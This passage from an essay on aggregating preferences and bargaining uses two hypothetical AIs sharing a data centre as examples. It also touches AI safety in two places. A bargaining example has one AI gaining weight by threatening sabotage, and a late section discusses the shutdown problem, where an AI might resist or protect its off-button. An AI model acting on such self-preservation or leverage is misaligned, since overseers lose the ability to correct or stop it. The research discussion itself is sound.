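The alternative is to combine the members' beliefs into one set, which requires a way to average them. A weighted sum, as in Gilboa and colleagues' result, causes problems when the group learns something. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows this with a second version of the duel. The first gentleman has the same utilities as before, but the second no longer minds dying, so he gets 1 from winning and 0 from losing. There are now three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man gives them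 probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Then both learn that the second man does not have a better weapon.

| | Value of the duel before the news | Chance that the first man wins, after the news | Value of the duel after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group that takes the ordinary average of beliefs | −0.75 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
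| Group that takes the geometric average of beliefs | −0.74 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Not fighting is worth 0 to everyone. Before the news, the group that uses ordinary averages assigns the three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. By Bayes' rule, ruling out the third should raise the first man's chance to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, which would make the duel worth 0.08, so the group plans to fight if it hears the news. But when the news comes, each man updates his own beliefs, their new estimates of that chance average only 0.72, and the group refuses to fight. Dietrich points out that because the group can't keep to its own plans, others could exploit it by offering it a series of bets on which it was sure to lose.

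The geometric average of the two men's probabilities for each possibility is the square root of their product, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. Ruling out a possibility divides each man's remaining probabilities by a constant. These constants factor out of the product and cancel in the rescaling, but they would not factor out of a sum. The group therefore reaches the same beliefs whether it averages first or updates first.

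Dietrich proves that, with at least three possible states of the world, essentially only one kind of rule lets a group always maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, respond continuously to its members' preferences, and be indifferent between two options whenever its members share the same beliefs and are all indifferent. These rules, which he calls linear-geometric, combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric average.

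The last of those conditions is weaker than the one Gilboa and colleagues use. People can share a belief because they disagree about something else. Some people might be sure that Brexit harms the British economy because they believe government advisers said so and can be trusted, and others because they believe the advisers denied it and are always wrong. Their agreement is no better founded than the two gentlemen's, so Dietrich requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree about everything.

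A linear-geometric group is as close to a textbook rational agent as people who disagree can get, but its choices are less efficient by its members' own beliefs. With equal weights, it would assign equal probability to red and green and cut the cake in half, although Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. A group whose members have lasting disagreements cannot both have coherent beliefs of its own and make every deal that its members want.

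Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that how to weigh people's interests is an ethical question and what to believe is an epistemic one, and they doubt that one theorem should settle both. They therefore look for gambles whose odds even people with very different beliefs will nearly agree on, such as a bet on a late decimal digit of some measured quantity. If a group respects unanimous preferences over these gambles, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members', but its beliefs can be anything. On this approach, the theorem AI and the medicine AI could fix their weights now and leave the question about the chips to whichever forecasting method had the best record.

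Some agents have no exact probabilities to average. In Truman Bewley's model, an agent has a range of plausible probabilities and considers one option at least as good as another only if that option does at least as well under all of them. Otherwise, the agent reserves judgment. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask what a group should conclude when its members reserve judgment. They consider the rule that if no member finds X at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either.

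This brings back dictatorship even when every member has the same range of probabilities, unless that range is a single point. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. It gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other, while the status quo gives both of them 0. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann expects 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and Bob expects 10 if it is 0.2, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. Yet the reform gives them a total of −40 in either state, so a group that weights them equally is certain that the status quo is better. As in the duel, Ann and Bob agree only because each has a different probability in mind.

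Kurata and Nakamura avoid dictatorship by applying the rule only where members want the same outcomes. The group's range of plausible probabilities must then include some weighted average of every selection that takes one plausible probability from each member. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) prove a similar result for members who are unsure what they want. There, the group must keep a weighted sum for every combination of the utility functions its members are considering. Groups like these violate completeness, so no single utility function and set of probabilities can represent them.

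### Patience

Members who agree on all the facts may still differ in how much they care about the future. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit next period at 90 per cent of the same benefit now, a benefit in two periods at 81 per cent, and so on. Suppose the theorem AI has a discount factor of 0.9, the medicine AI has a discount factor of 0.5, and their group weights them equally.

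The group can have a hardware upgrade now worth 10 to each AI, or a better one next period worth 14 to each. The earlier upgrade scores 10 + 10 = 20 and the later one scores 14 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.5 = 19.6, so the group takes the upgrade now. If both upgrades are delayed by one period, the earlier one scores 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5 = 14 and the later one scores 14 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.25 = 14.84, so the group prefers to wait. Neither AI ever reverses its preference like this. The theorem AI would wait in both cases, and the medicine AI would take the earlier upgrade in both.

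*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that a group is present-biased, or less patient about immediate choices than about distant ones, whenever it maximises a weighted sum of utilities for members who differ only in patience. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a benefit t periods away at 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value, which is the hyperbolic pattern that psychologists have found in individual people. Jackson and Yariv also prove that any collective utility function, whether or not it is a weighted sum, must follow a single member's preferences if it respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent in their sense. When they asked people in a laboratory to choose for groups whose members differed in patience, three-quarters of the choosers were present-biased and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

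If the two AIs return to equal weights when the next period arrives, they face the original choice again, take the upgrade worth 10, and abandon their plan to wait. They can avoid this by fixing the weights once and judging everything from the starting date. But the medicine AI's stake in later periods then shrinks much faster than the theorem AI's, so the theorem AI comes to dominate. Its effective weight is 1.8 times the medicine AI's after one period, about 19 times after five, and about 357 times after ten.

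The arithmetic is the same as in Critch's theorem, with discount factors in place of probabilities. Jackson and Yariv draw a similar comparison with Mongin's result, matching periods of time to states of the world.

Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016), think that this drift answers the impossibility result. They point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also requires the group to rank future options in the same way at every date. Without that requirement, a group that maximises a weighted sum can keep to its plans without a dictator, but only if each member's weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by its discount factor once for each period that has passed. They add that the laboratory subjects made only one-off choices, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have abandoned a plan.

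Millner and Heal defend the drifting weights with the example of twin sisters who inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. If a planner divided the remaining money equally ten years later, Bertha would in effect pay for Ada's spending. By the same reasoning, the medicine AI's small weight in period five is not unfair, because it had its share early. It would still gain by renegotiating, so the arrangement is stable only if the deal is binding.

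Pitis proves a version of the impossibility result for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to maximise a stream of rewards. Usually the reward depends only on the system's current situation and action. Pitis shows that a system serving several objectives with different discount factors cannot respect them all and keep to its plans unless its rewards also depend on past events.

His example is a procrastinator who gets 0.5 from each day of play, with a discount factor of 0.5, and 0.3 from each day of work, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.0, and playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.2. But an agent that adds up the two objectives anew each day prefers the second plan every day, so it always plays and never works, which is worth only 1.0. The agent can avoid this by storing one extra number for each objective, its current weight,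 and multiplying it by that objective's discount factor at each step.

Even so, Pitis doesn't recommend following the starting weights forever, because that would let the first decision-makers rule later ones, whose preferences may have changed. He suggests moving the weights partway back towards fresh ones at each step. The procrastinator can still play once and then start working, and the first decision-makers' influence gradually fades, though the group becomes a little less consistent.

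## How bargaining fixes each member's weight

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the members' weights. If the members formed the group by bargaining, the weights depend on what each could have had without a deal. "The Bargaining Problem", the paper that introduced Bill and Jack, gives the best-known account of how.

### Nash's solution

Nash asked what two equally skilled bargainers should expect to get, given the feasible deals and the disagreement point. He did not describe any offers or counter-offers. Instead, he looked for conditions that any reasonable answer should meet. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, sets them out as four axioms:

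- Efficiency: no other feasible deal is better for one bargainer without being worse for the other.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one bargainer's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the deal.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two bargainers leaves the set of feasible gains unchanged, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the bargainers still choose it.

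Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He defended independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain deal should also be willing to rule out some of the other deals beforehand.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms selects the deal with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. For Bill and Jack, it selects gains of 12 and 5, whose product is 60, over gains of 14 and 4 (product 56) or 6 and 7 (product 42).

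The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains and rescales both utilities so that each bargainer gains 1 from it. No feasible deal can then have total gains above 2. If one did, the bargainers could mix it with the (1, 1) deal by lottery, and a mixture close enough to (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two bargainers and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every point in the square were feasible, the bargainers would choose (1, 1) by efficiency and symmetry. Shrinking the square to the real feasible set removes only deals they would not have chosen, so by IIA they still choose (1, 1). By scale invariance, they choose the same deal in the original units.

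The same line gives the weights. In the rescaled units, the deal maximises the plain sum of utilities. The rescaling divided each bargainer's gain by what that bargainer gets from the deal, so in the original units the deal maximises

u₁/g₁ + u₂/g₂,

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gains. Each member's weight is proportional to one over that member's gain, and the same holds for larger groups. Jack's utility therefore counts 12/5, or 2.4, times as much as Bill's. (Their deal is at a corner of the frontier, so any ratio between 2 and 3 would also select it.)

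With these weights, Bill's gain and Jack's gain add the same amount to the sum. The two men had no common unit of utility before the deal, and the weights derived from it provide one, much as Shapley suggested. A weight means little on its own, because doubling all of Jack's utilities would halve his weight without changing the deal. It becomes informative when the utilities stay fixed and something else about the bargain changes.

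### Outside offers and threats

Suppose the theorem AI's utility is u₁, the medicine AI's is u₂, and the frontier of feasible deals is u₁ = 12 − u₂². Raising the medicine AI's utility from 0 to 1 lowers the theorem AI's by 1, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the theorem AI's by a further 3.

If both AIs get 0 without a deal, Nash's rule maximises (12 − u₂²)u₂. The derivative, 12 − 3u₂², is zero at u₂ = 2, so the theorem AI gets 8 and the medicine AI gets 2. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/2, or 1 to 4. A single agent that maximised u₁ + 4u₂ would choose the same plan.

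Now suppose another data centre offers to host the theorem AI on terms worth 9 to it. The disagreement point moves to (9, 0), and the rule maximises (3 − u₂²)u₂, which peaks at u₂ = 1. The AIs agree on utilities of 11 and 1, with gains of 2 and 1, so the weights are now 1 to 2. The AIs' values and the feasible plans haven't changed, and the theorem AI never takes the offer. But the pair now maximises u₁ + 2u₂, so it would give up only half as much of the theorem AI's utility as before for the same small gain to the medicine AI.

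A threat can have the same effect as an outside offer. Suppose there is no outside offer, but the theorem AI can commit to sabotage that would leave the medicine AI at −4.5 if talks failed. Nash's rule then maximises (12 − u₂²)(u₂ + 4.5), which also peaks at u₂ = 1. The gains are 11 and 5.5, and the weights are again 1 to 2. An observer could not tell from the pair's later choices whether an offer or a threat had shaped their joint aim. Nash's paper on Bill and Jack rules out threats by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent.

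Outside offers matter less to the joint aim if the members can pay each other. Nash considers bargainers who have money and value each extra dollar equally. They choose the exchange of goods with the largest total value in dollars, then use a payment to equalise their profits. If the utilities in Bill and Jack's table were dollars, Bill could give up only his book, take the pen, toy and knife, and pay Jack $9, so that each gained $9. A better outside offer for Jack would raise the payment, but the goods would go to the same people. Here, measuring value in dollars fixes the weights, and bargaining power affects only the payment.

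### A process that leads to the same deal

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived a solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. Many economists have since looked for other procedures that lead to the same result. Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2024) cites about twenty such papers, including Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 paper, whose model of alternating offers has become the standard one.

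In Rubinstein's model, one party proposes a deal, and the other can accept it or make a counter-proposal in the next round, and so on until someone accepts. Suppose each round of waiting reduces the value of any deal to both AIs by 10 per cent. In equilibrium, each AI offers the other just enough to make it indifferent between accepting now and having its own proposal accepted a round later. The theorem AI's proposal is therefore worth 0.9 times as much to the medicine AI as its own proposal, and the same holds for the theorem AI when the medicine AI proposes.

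The two proposals therefore have the same product of gains, because switching between them multiplies one gain by 0.9 and divides the other by 0.9. They must lie on either side of the point where the product is largest. With no outside offer, the theorem AI would propose 8.41 for itself and 1.89 for the medicine AI, while the medicine AI would propose 7.57 for the theorem AI and 2.10 for itself. If a round of delay reduces the gains by only 1 per cent, the proposals are (8.04, 1.99) and (7.96, 2.01). As the loss per round shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and both proposals approach Nash's deal of 8 and 2.

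In the model, an outside offer can also affect the bargain in two ways. If the theorem AI receives its 9 while the talks are deadlocked, the AIs end up near 11 and 1. But if it has to leave for good to get the 9, the medicine AI only has to offer it slightly more than 9, and they settle near 9 and 1.73. An outside offer of 7 that also required leaving would change nothing, because the theorem AI already expects 8 from the bargain.

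Patience counts as bargaining power here. If the medicine AI discounts delay at half the theorem AI's rate, its gain is squared in the product. The deal then gives the theorem AI 6 and the medicine AI 2.45, with weights of about 1 to 4.9. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, define a family of weighted Nash solutions by raising the members' gains to different powers. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining* reaches the same family through a two-step process in which the players first use their bargaining power to settle a set of admissible weights, and an arbitrator then picks weights and an outcome for each dispute.

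### Rival rules

Most critics of Nash's solution object to IIA. Nalebuff gives the example of Abe and Bea dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe is full after two-thirds. If Abe wanted the whole serving too, they would split it equally. His smaller appetite only removes options they would not have chosen, so by IIA they still split it equally, which gives Abe 75 per cent of what he wants and Bea 50 per cent. William Thomson, whom Nakada and Nakamura quote, asked why, when a member loses options in this way, the compromise should "be prevented from moving against him".

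Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives each member the same fraction of the most that member could gain. Abe and Bea would each get three-fifths of what they want, which for Bea is three-fifths of the serving. The relative utilitarian rule instead maximises the sum of these fractions. It gives Abe his full two-thirds, because each spoonful satisfies a larger share of his appetite than of hers.

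Nalebuff faced a version of this dispute when his company negotiated with a company two thousand times its size. Together they could save $5 million on ingredients. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money meant less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that if money meant so little to the larger company, it could easily give up the $4 million. Nash's axioms lead to different deals depending on whether the parties measure gains from no agreement or sacrifices from their ideal. Bea gets two-thirds of the broccoli when the parties measure sacrifices. Nalebuff shows that, under a weaker form of IIA, any efficient rule that produces the same deal under both measures must produce one between the relative utilitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky deals.

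For the two AIs, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Deal with no outside offer | Weights | Deal when disagreement gives the theorem AI 9 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 8 and 2 | 1 to 4 | 11 and 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.42 and 2.14 | 1 to 4.28 | 10.85 and 1.07 | 1 to 2.14 |
| Relative utilitarian | 9 and 1.73 | 1 to 3.46 | 11.25 and 0.87 | 1 to 1.73 |

The three rules give the medicine AI different amounts, but under each of them the offer halves its relative weight. So outside options affect the joint aim whether or not one accepts Nash's disputed axiom.

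*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) weakens IIA by applying it only when the most that each member could get is the same for everyone, both before and after the options shrink. The resulting class of rules has Nash's rule at one extreme and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at the other. Every rule in the class multiplies the members' gains together, with each gain raised to a power that can vary with the deal being evaluated.

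Nakada and Nakamura weaken the axiom in a different direction, for groups that have several standards and no agreed way to combine them. Such a group might be unable to rank an equal outcome against a richer but unequal one. If a better equal outcome becomes available, the group should be able to drop the old equal outcome and keep the unequal one among its choices, but the usual version of IIA for rules that can select several outcomes forbids this. Their "coarse" solutions allow it. In some of them, one deal beats another only if it ranks higher under each of several weighted Nash rules. Like the groups that reserve judgment, such a group has no single set of weights.

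### Two axioms called independence

IIA is a requirement on what bargainers settle on when fewer deals are available, whereas the independence axiom for lotteries is about their preferences. De Clippel's *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (2009) separates the two by restating Nash's theory in terms of goods instead of utilities. In that version, the bargainers' preferences satisfy the lottery axiom, and IIA applies to the set of agreements open to them.

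A group's choice can be unaffected by the removal of unchosen deals and still violate the lottery axiom. As long as the disagreement point is fixed, Nash's rule ranks every deal by the same product of gains, so removing an unchosen deal never changes the choice. But the rule violates the lottery axiom, as does any group that multiplies its members' expected utilities. Peitler's example is an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to either of two people. Nash's rule selects a coin toss over giving the item to either person outright. The frontier is flat in this case, so the weighted sum ranks the coin toss equal to both of those options. On a curved frontier, the weighted sum selects Nash's deal without a tie.

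The relative utilitarian rule has the opposite strengths. Peitler shows that it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, scale invariance, weak versions of symmetry and IIA, and a formal condition that randomising never makes the group strictly better or worse off. Full IIA is incompatible with the other conditions because a scale-invariant weighted sum has to take its units from the bargain itself, such as from the best result open to each member, and removing an unchosen deal can change those units. Peitler accepts that the group may have a different utility function for each set of feasible deals, so it may act like several expected-utility maximisers over a series of bargains, even though it acts like a single one within each bargain.

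### One large bargain or many small ones

The two AIs lost out when they settled Monday's and Tuesday's computing separately, and the same can happen with chance events. Suppose a coin toss decides which chips the data centre receives. On heads, the theorem AI could gain up to 10 from the chips or the medicine AI up to 2, and on tails these limits are swapped. In each case, one AI's gain trades off against the other's along a straight line, and both get 0 without a deal.

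If the AIs wait until after the toss to bargain, Nash's rule gives the theorem AI 5 and the medicine AI 1 on heads, and the reverse on tails, so each expects 3. If they bargain before the toss, they can agree to give all the chips to whichever AI has more to gain, and each expects 5. This is the Nash deal for the combined bargain because the two AIs are in identical positions before the toss and no feasible plan gives them a larger total.

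In the separate bargains, the medicine AI's utility counts five times as much as the theorem AI's on heads and one-fifth as much on tails. The combined bargain can give their utilities equal weight on both heads and tails. It makes the AIs efficient across both results of the toss and lets a single utility function, the sum of their own, represent the pair.

The outside offer causes a similar loss if it comes and goes. Suppose the theorem AI has the offer of 9 in half of all weeks, and the AIs bargain afresh each week. They get (8, 2) in weeks without the offer and (11, 1) in weeks with it, for an average of (9.5, 1.5). If they make one deal in advance, the disagreement point is the average of the two weekly ones, (4.5, 0), and Nash's rule gives them (9.5, 1.58) every week. The medicine AI does better, the theorem AI does no worse, and the group's aim no longer changes from week to week.

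A bargaining rule is linear if bargaining before a coin toss leads to the average of the deals the parties would have made after it. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that any linear rule that satisfies a Pareto condition must maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with fixed weights. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds a converse for two people, in which the rule must also break ties in an egalitarian way. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker form of linearity and obtains the relative utilitarian rule.

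None of the three rules in the table is fully linear, because each rule's weights depend on the particular bargain. Bargainers who use such rules therefore act as one agent with stable aims only across the situations that a single bargain covers. To have a lasting joint aim, they need a single deal that covers every situation they might face, including those in which one of them later gets a better offer.

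Bargainers often have good reason to combine their deals. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) compared three ways for two self-interested agents to settle several issues when both agents face deadlines and lose value through delay: as a package, one after another, or in separate simultaneous talks. Negotiating the issues as a package was optimal for each agent. Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2007) found that, under certain assumptions about future bargains, the relative utilitarian rule offers each person the highest expected utility of any scale-invariant rule.

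Even so, one party may prefer to wait. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, the AIs can divide gains that add up to 2, and if it lands tails, they can start a joint project that gives the theorem AI 4 and the medicine AI 1. If they bargain after the toss, they split the gains equally on heads, so the theorem AI expects 2.5 and the medicine AI expects 1. If they use Nash's rule beforehand, the medicine AI receives everything on heads to make up for the unequal project, and they expect 2 and 1.5. The theorem AI would do better to delay, so two AIs that follow Nash's rule might never reach the combined bargain that would give them a single aim. Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, devised a rule that removes this incentive, so that parties who follow it always prefer to agree at once.

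A combined bargain also creates a loser, who has a reason to reopen the deal. In the chips example, the medicine AI gets nothing on heads, which is no more than it would have if cooperation broke down. If it reopened the deal, it could hope for the 1 that Nash's rule would give it in a fresh bargain, and the theorem AI would lose 5. On tails, the theorem AI has the same reason to reopen the deal. Both AIs can foresee this before the toss, so unless something enforces the agreement, its promise of 5 each on average is worth only the 3 they would get by bargaining afterwards.

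## Groups that are not expected-utility maximisers: vetoes and fairness

Many groups never agree on how to weight their members' utilities. A committee may act only when nobody objects, and a couple may let whoever lost the last argument win the next one. Such groups can stay together for decades and deal with outsiders as a unit, even though their choices violate the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem. Vetoes violate completeness, and some ideas of fairness violate independence. Some researchers think these groups have an incentive to bargain until they satisfy the axioms. Others think a well-run group can go on violating them, in which case being representable as an expected-utility maximiser is too strict a test of unity.

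### Vetoes leave gaps

Suppose the two AIs in the data centre agree to keep their present schedule unless both prefer another. The theorem AI would veto a schedule that produced many more medicines but slightly fewer theorems. If they had started with that schedule, the medicine AI would have vetoed a return to the present one. The pair has a gap in its preferences, like the person torn between music and law. It is not indifferent between the two schedules, because slightly improving either one would not break the deadlock.

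Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness as early as 1962. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can be described by a set of utility functions if it satisfies the other standard axioms. The agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p has at least as high an expected value under every function in the set. Where the functions disagree, the agent has no preference. For a pair with vetoes, the set consists of the two members' utility functions.

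*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) extended Harsanyi's theorem to such groups. If the members have complete preferences and the group respects every preference they share, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of the members', but the weights can vary within a range. Suppose a unit of the medicine AI's utility counts for between half and twice as much as a unit of the theorem AI's. The pair accepts a change that gains the medicine AI 3 and costs the theorem AI 1, because the weighted sum rises at every ratio in the range. If the medicine AI would gain only 1.5, the weighted sum rises at a ratio of 2 but falls at a ratio of one-half, so the pair has no preference.

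With full vetoes, the range includes every ratio, while in Harsanyi's theorem it contains only one. Any agreement that narrows the range therefore brings a group closer to having one utility function, even if more than one ratio remains.

### The pizza contract

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that groups with vetoes do have reason to narrow the range. Wentworth had earlier believed that a market of utility-maximising traders does not itself maximise a utility function. He changed his mind when Nate Soares pointed out that traders can sign contracts as well as swap goods.

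In one example, John and David share a pizza and get a few chances to swap it for one with a different, randomly chosen topping. They swap only if both prefer the new topping.

| Topping | Utility to John | Utility to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

No utility function fits John and David's joint preferences. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Treating each deadlock as a tie would make mushroom as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni, so mushroom would be as good as pepperoni. But both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

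They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks all five toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both men gain depends on how often each promise applies. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and then receive a single offer. If they have mushroom, they are offered anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they are offered pepperoni. Without the contract they keep what they have, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. With the contract they accept the offer, so they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

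If they start with anchovy 80 per cent of the time, the same contract hurts David. He gives up anchovy far more often than he gets it, and his average falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Making his promise depend on chance fixes this. When they sign, a random draw decides whether David gives up his veto, with a one-quarter chance that he does. They then gain anchovy as often as they lose it, so the contract's only overall effect is to shift 20 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni. David's average rises to 2.8, and John's rises from 1.2 to 1.4.

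If the draw leaves David with his veto, a single utility function can still describe the pair's choices, because John's promise means the pair now ranks anchovy above mushroom. The function can therefore give anchovy and pepperoni equal utility without contradiction.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works in general. Whenever a group prefers B to A but cannot rank some third option C against either, a contract of this kind can shift some probability from A to B without changing the probability of C. Once no such trio remains, the options fall into ordered sets, and the group cannot rank options within the same set against each other. Numbering the sets in order gives a utility function. So groups with vetoes have an incentive to keep signing contracts until they have a utility function.

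If this is right, a third party could profit from deadlocked groups by arranging the contract for a share of the gains. One commenter imagined an entrepreneur asking Bay Area residents who block each other's projects to each give up some vetoes with carefully chosen probabilities.

The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers, since otherwise they may not agree on the probabilities. It also assumes that contracts are cheap, that neither man can gain too much by hiding his tastes, and that the offers are possible in both directions. A commenter gave the counterexample of two castaways waiting for a rescue boat with room for only one. Neither would sign away his place, because no later offer could make up for losing it.

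### Planning ahead instead

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley blamed John and David's losses on their rule of considering each swap by itself, without asking what it might lead to. He proposed a different rule, which he called Caprice after a similar one by Brian Weatherson. An agent should rule out a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in a result that is at least as good by all the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It can then choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

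Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. They can't stop at mushroom, because they can get pepperoni, which both prefer. So they take the anchovy, and may then either keep it or swap it for pepperoni. They never end up with something both like less than an available alternative, yet they have no fixed ranking of anchovy against the other two. If only mushroom and anchovy were on offer, they could choose either.

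An individual with gaps in its preferences can follow this rule without doing worse by its own preferences. John, however, has to give up mushroom without knowing whether David will agree to pepperoni, and if David refuses, John is left with anchovy, which he likes less. A committee would therefore have to give up some of its vetoes to follow Thornley's rule. It would need an agreement nearly as binding as the pizza contract, although its preferences would remain incomplete.

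Thornley also argued that an agent has no reason to complete its preferences, whether or not it can foresee the offers it will get. An agent that can foresee them can follow the rule without completing its preferences. An agent that can't foresee them does not know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Thornley showed that it may not help even if a far-sighted designer completes a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B. In half of all cases, taking B leads to a later offer of an improved A, and in the other half, taking A leads to a later offer of an improved B. If the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one-half whatever p is.

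Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. When John and David decide about the anchovy, they may not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. He thought that small diagrams of known choices hide this problem, and that a world with many possible trades would favour complete preferences.

Thornley replied that the rule also covers uncertain offers, because the agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what it would do next. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a pepperoni offer, which the pair would accept. Taking the anchovy is then worth 2.4 to David and 2.2 to John. Mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so both prefer to take the anchovy. If the chance is 40 per cent, taking the anchovy is worth 2.6 to David but 1.8 to John. John then prefers mushroom while David still prefers the anchovy, so the rule allows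 either choice.

Thornley is right that an agent can avoid bad sequences of trades without first completing its preferences. But a pair that plans carefully enough to avoid them begins to resemble a maximiser. If John and David compare complete plans, and can also choose between plans by lottery, then by the earlier argument about efficient plans, any plan they cannot jointly improve on maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Their preferences are incomplete only in the sense that they could have picked a different plan, with different weights.

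### Can the gaps last?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's reply into a formal result. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any of them that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan when it strictly prefers another available plan. With a suitable method of planning, this holds even when the chance of an event depends on what the agent intends to do afterwards.

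Petersen also asks whether a long series of choices gradually forces the agent to behave as if its preferences were complete, and calls this effect trammelling. Petersen imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there. This doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could equally well have set off towards the water.

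Some trammelling occurs when the agent meets options it had never considered, but Petersen proves that it is limited. Suppose an agent can compare two outcomes only if they belong to the same category, and within a category it prefers more money. However many unforeseen choices it faces, it never has to form a preference between the best outcome in one category and the best in another.

Wentworth was not persuaded, and argued in the discussion below the paper that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens at once. Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks B from a menu of A, an improved A, and B might pick the improved A if it saw the same menu again.

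Both are right about unity, but in different situations. If a group makes one plan that covers everything it will ever face, an outsider dealing with it won't be able to tell it from a maximiser. If the group keeps meeting situations it hadn't planned for, the gaps in its preferences can reappear, and Petersen's limit on trammelling applies to exactly those situations.

Thornley wants the gaps to last because they might solve the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a capable AI that neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause its own shutdown. An AI with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown would have no reason to use resources to change when it is shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related proposal for AI assistants. An assistant with several utility functions acts only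 if all of them rank one action above the others, and otherwise remains undecided. Because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, such an assistant should also be less certain, and so defer to its human user more often.

Wentworth worries that an AI of this sort resembles a group of two members, one that cares about what happens if the button is pressed and one that cares about what happens if it isn't. If those two could trade, the AI might start pressing the button in some situations and protecting it in others. Petersen answered that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not contain any such members. Thornley's proposal also sets conditions on how the agent chooses.

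A group with complete preferences may still not maximise expected utility. A commenter on the pizza post pointed out that a complete ranking of toppings does not guarantee independence, and suspected that the contracts that make the group's preferences complete might cause it to violate independence. Wentworth said he had not looked into this. Other researchers had already found groups that violate independence because of the deals that hold them together.

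### Alice, Bob and California

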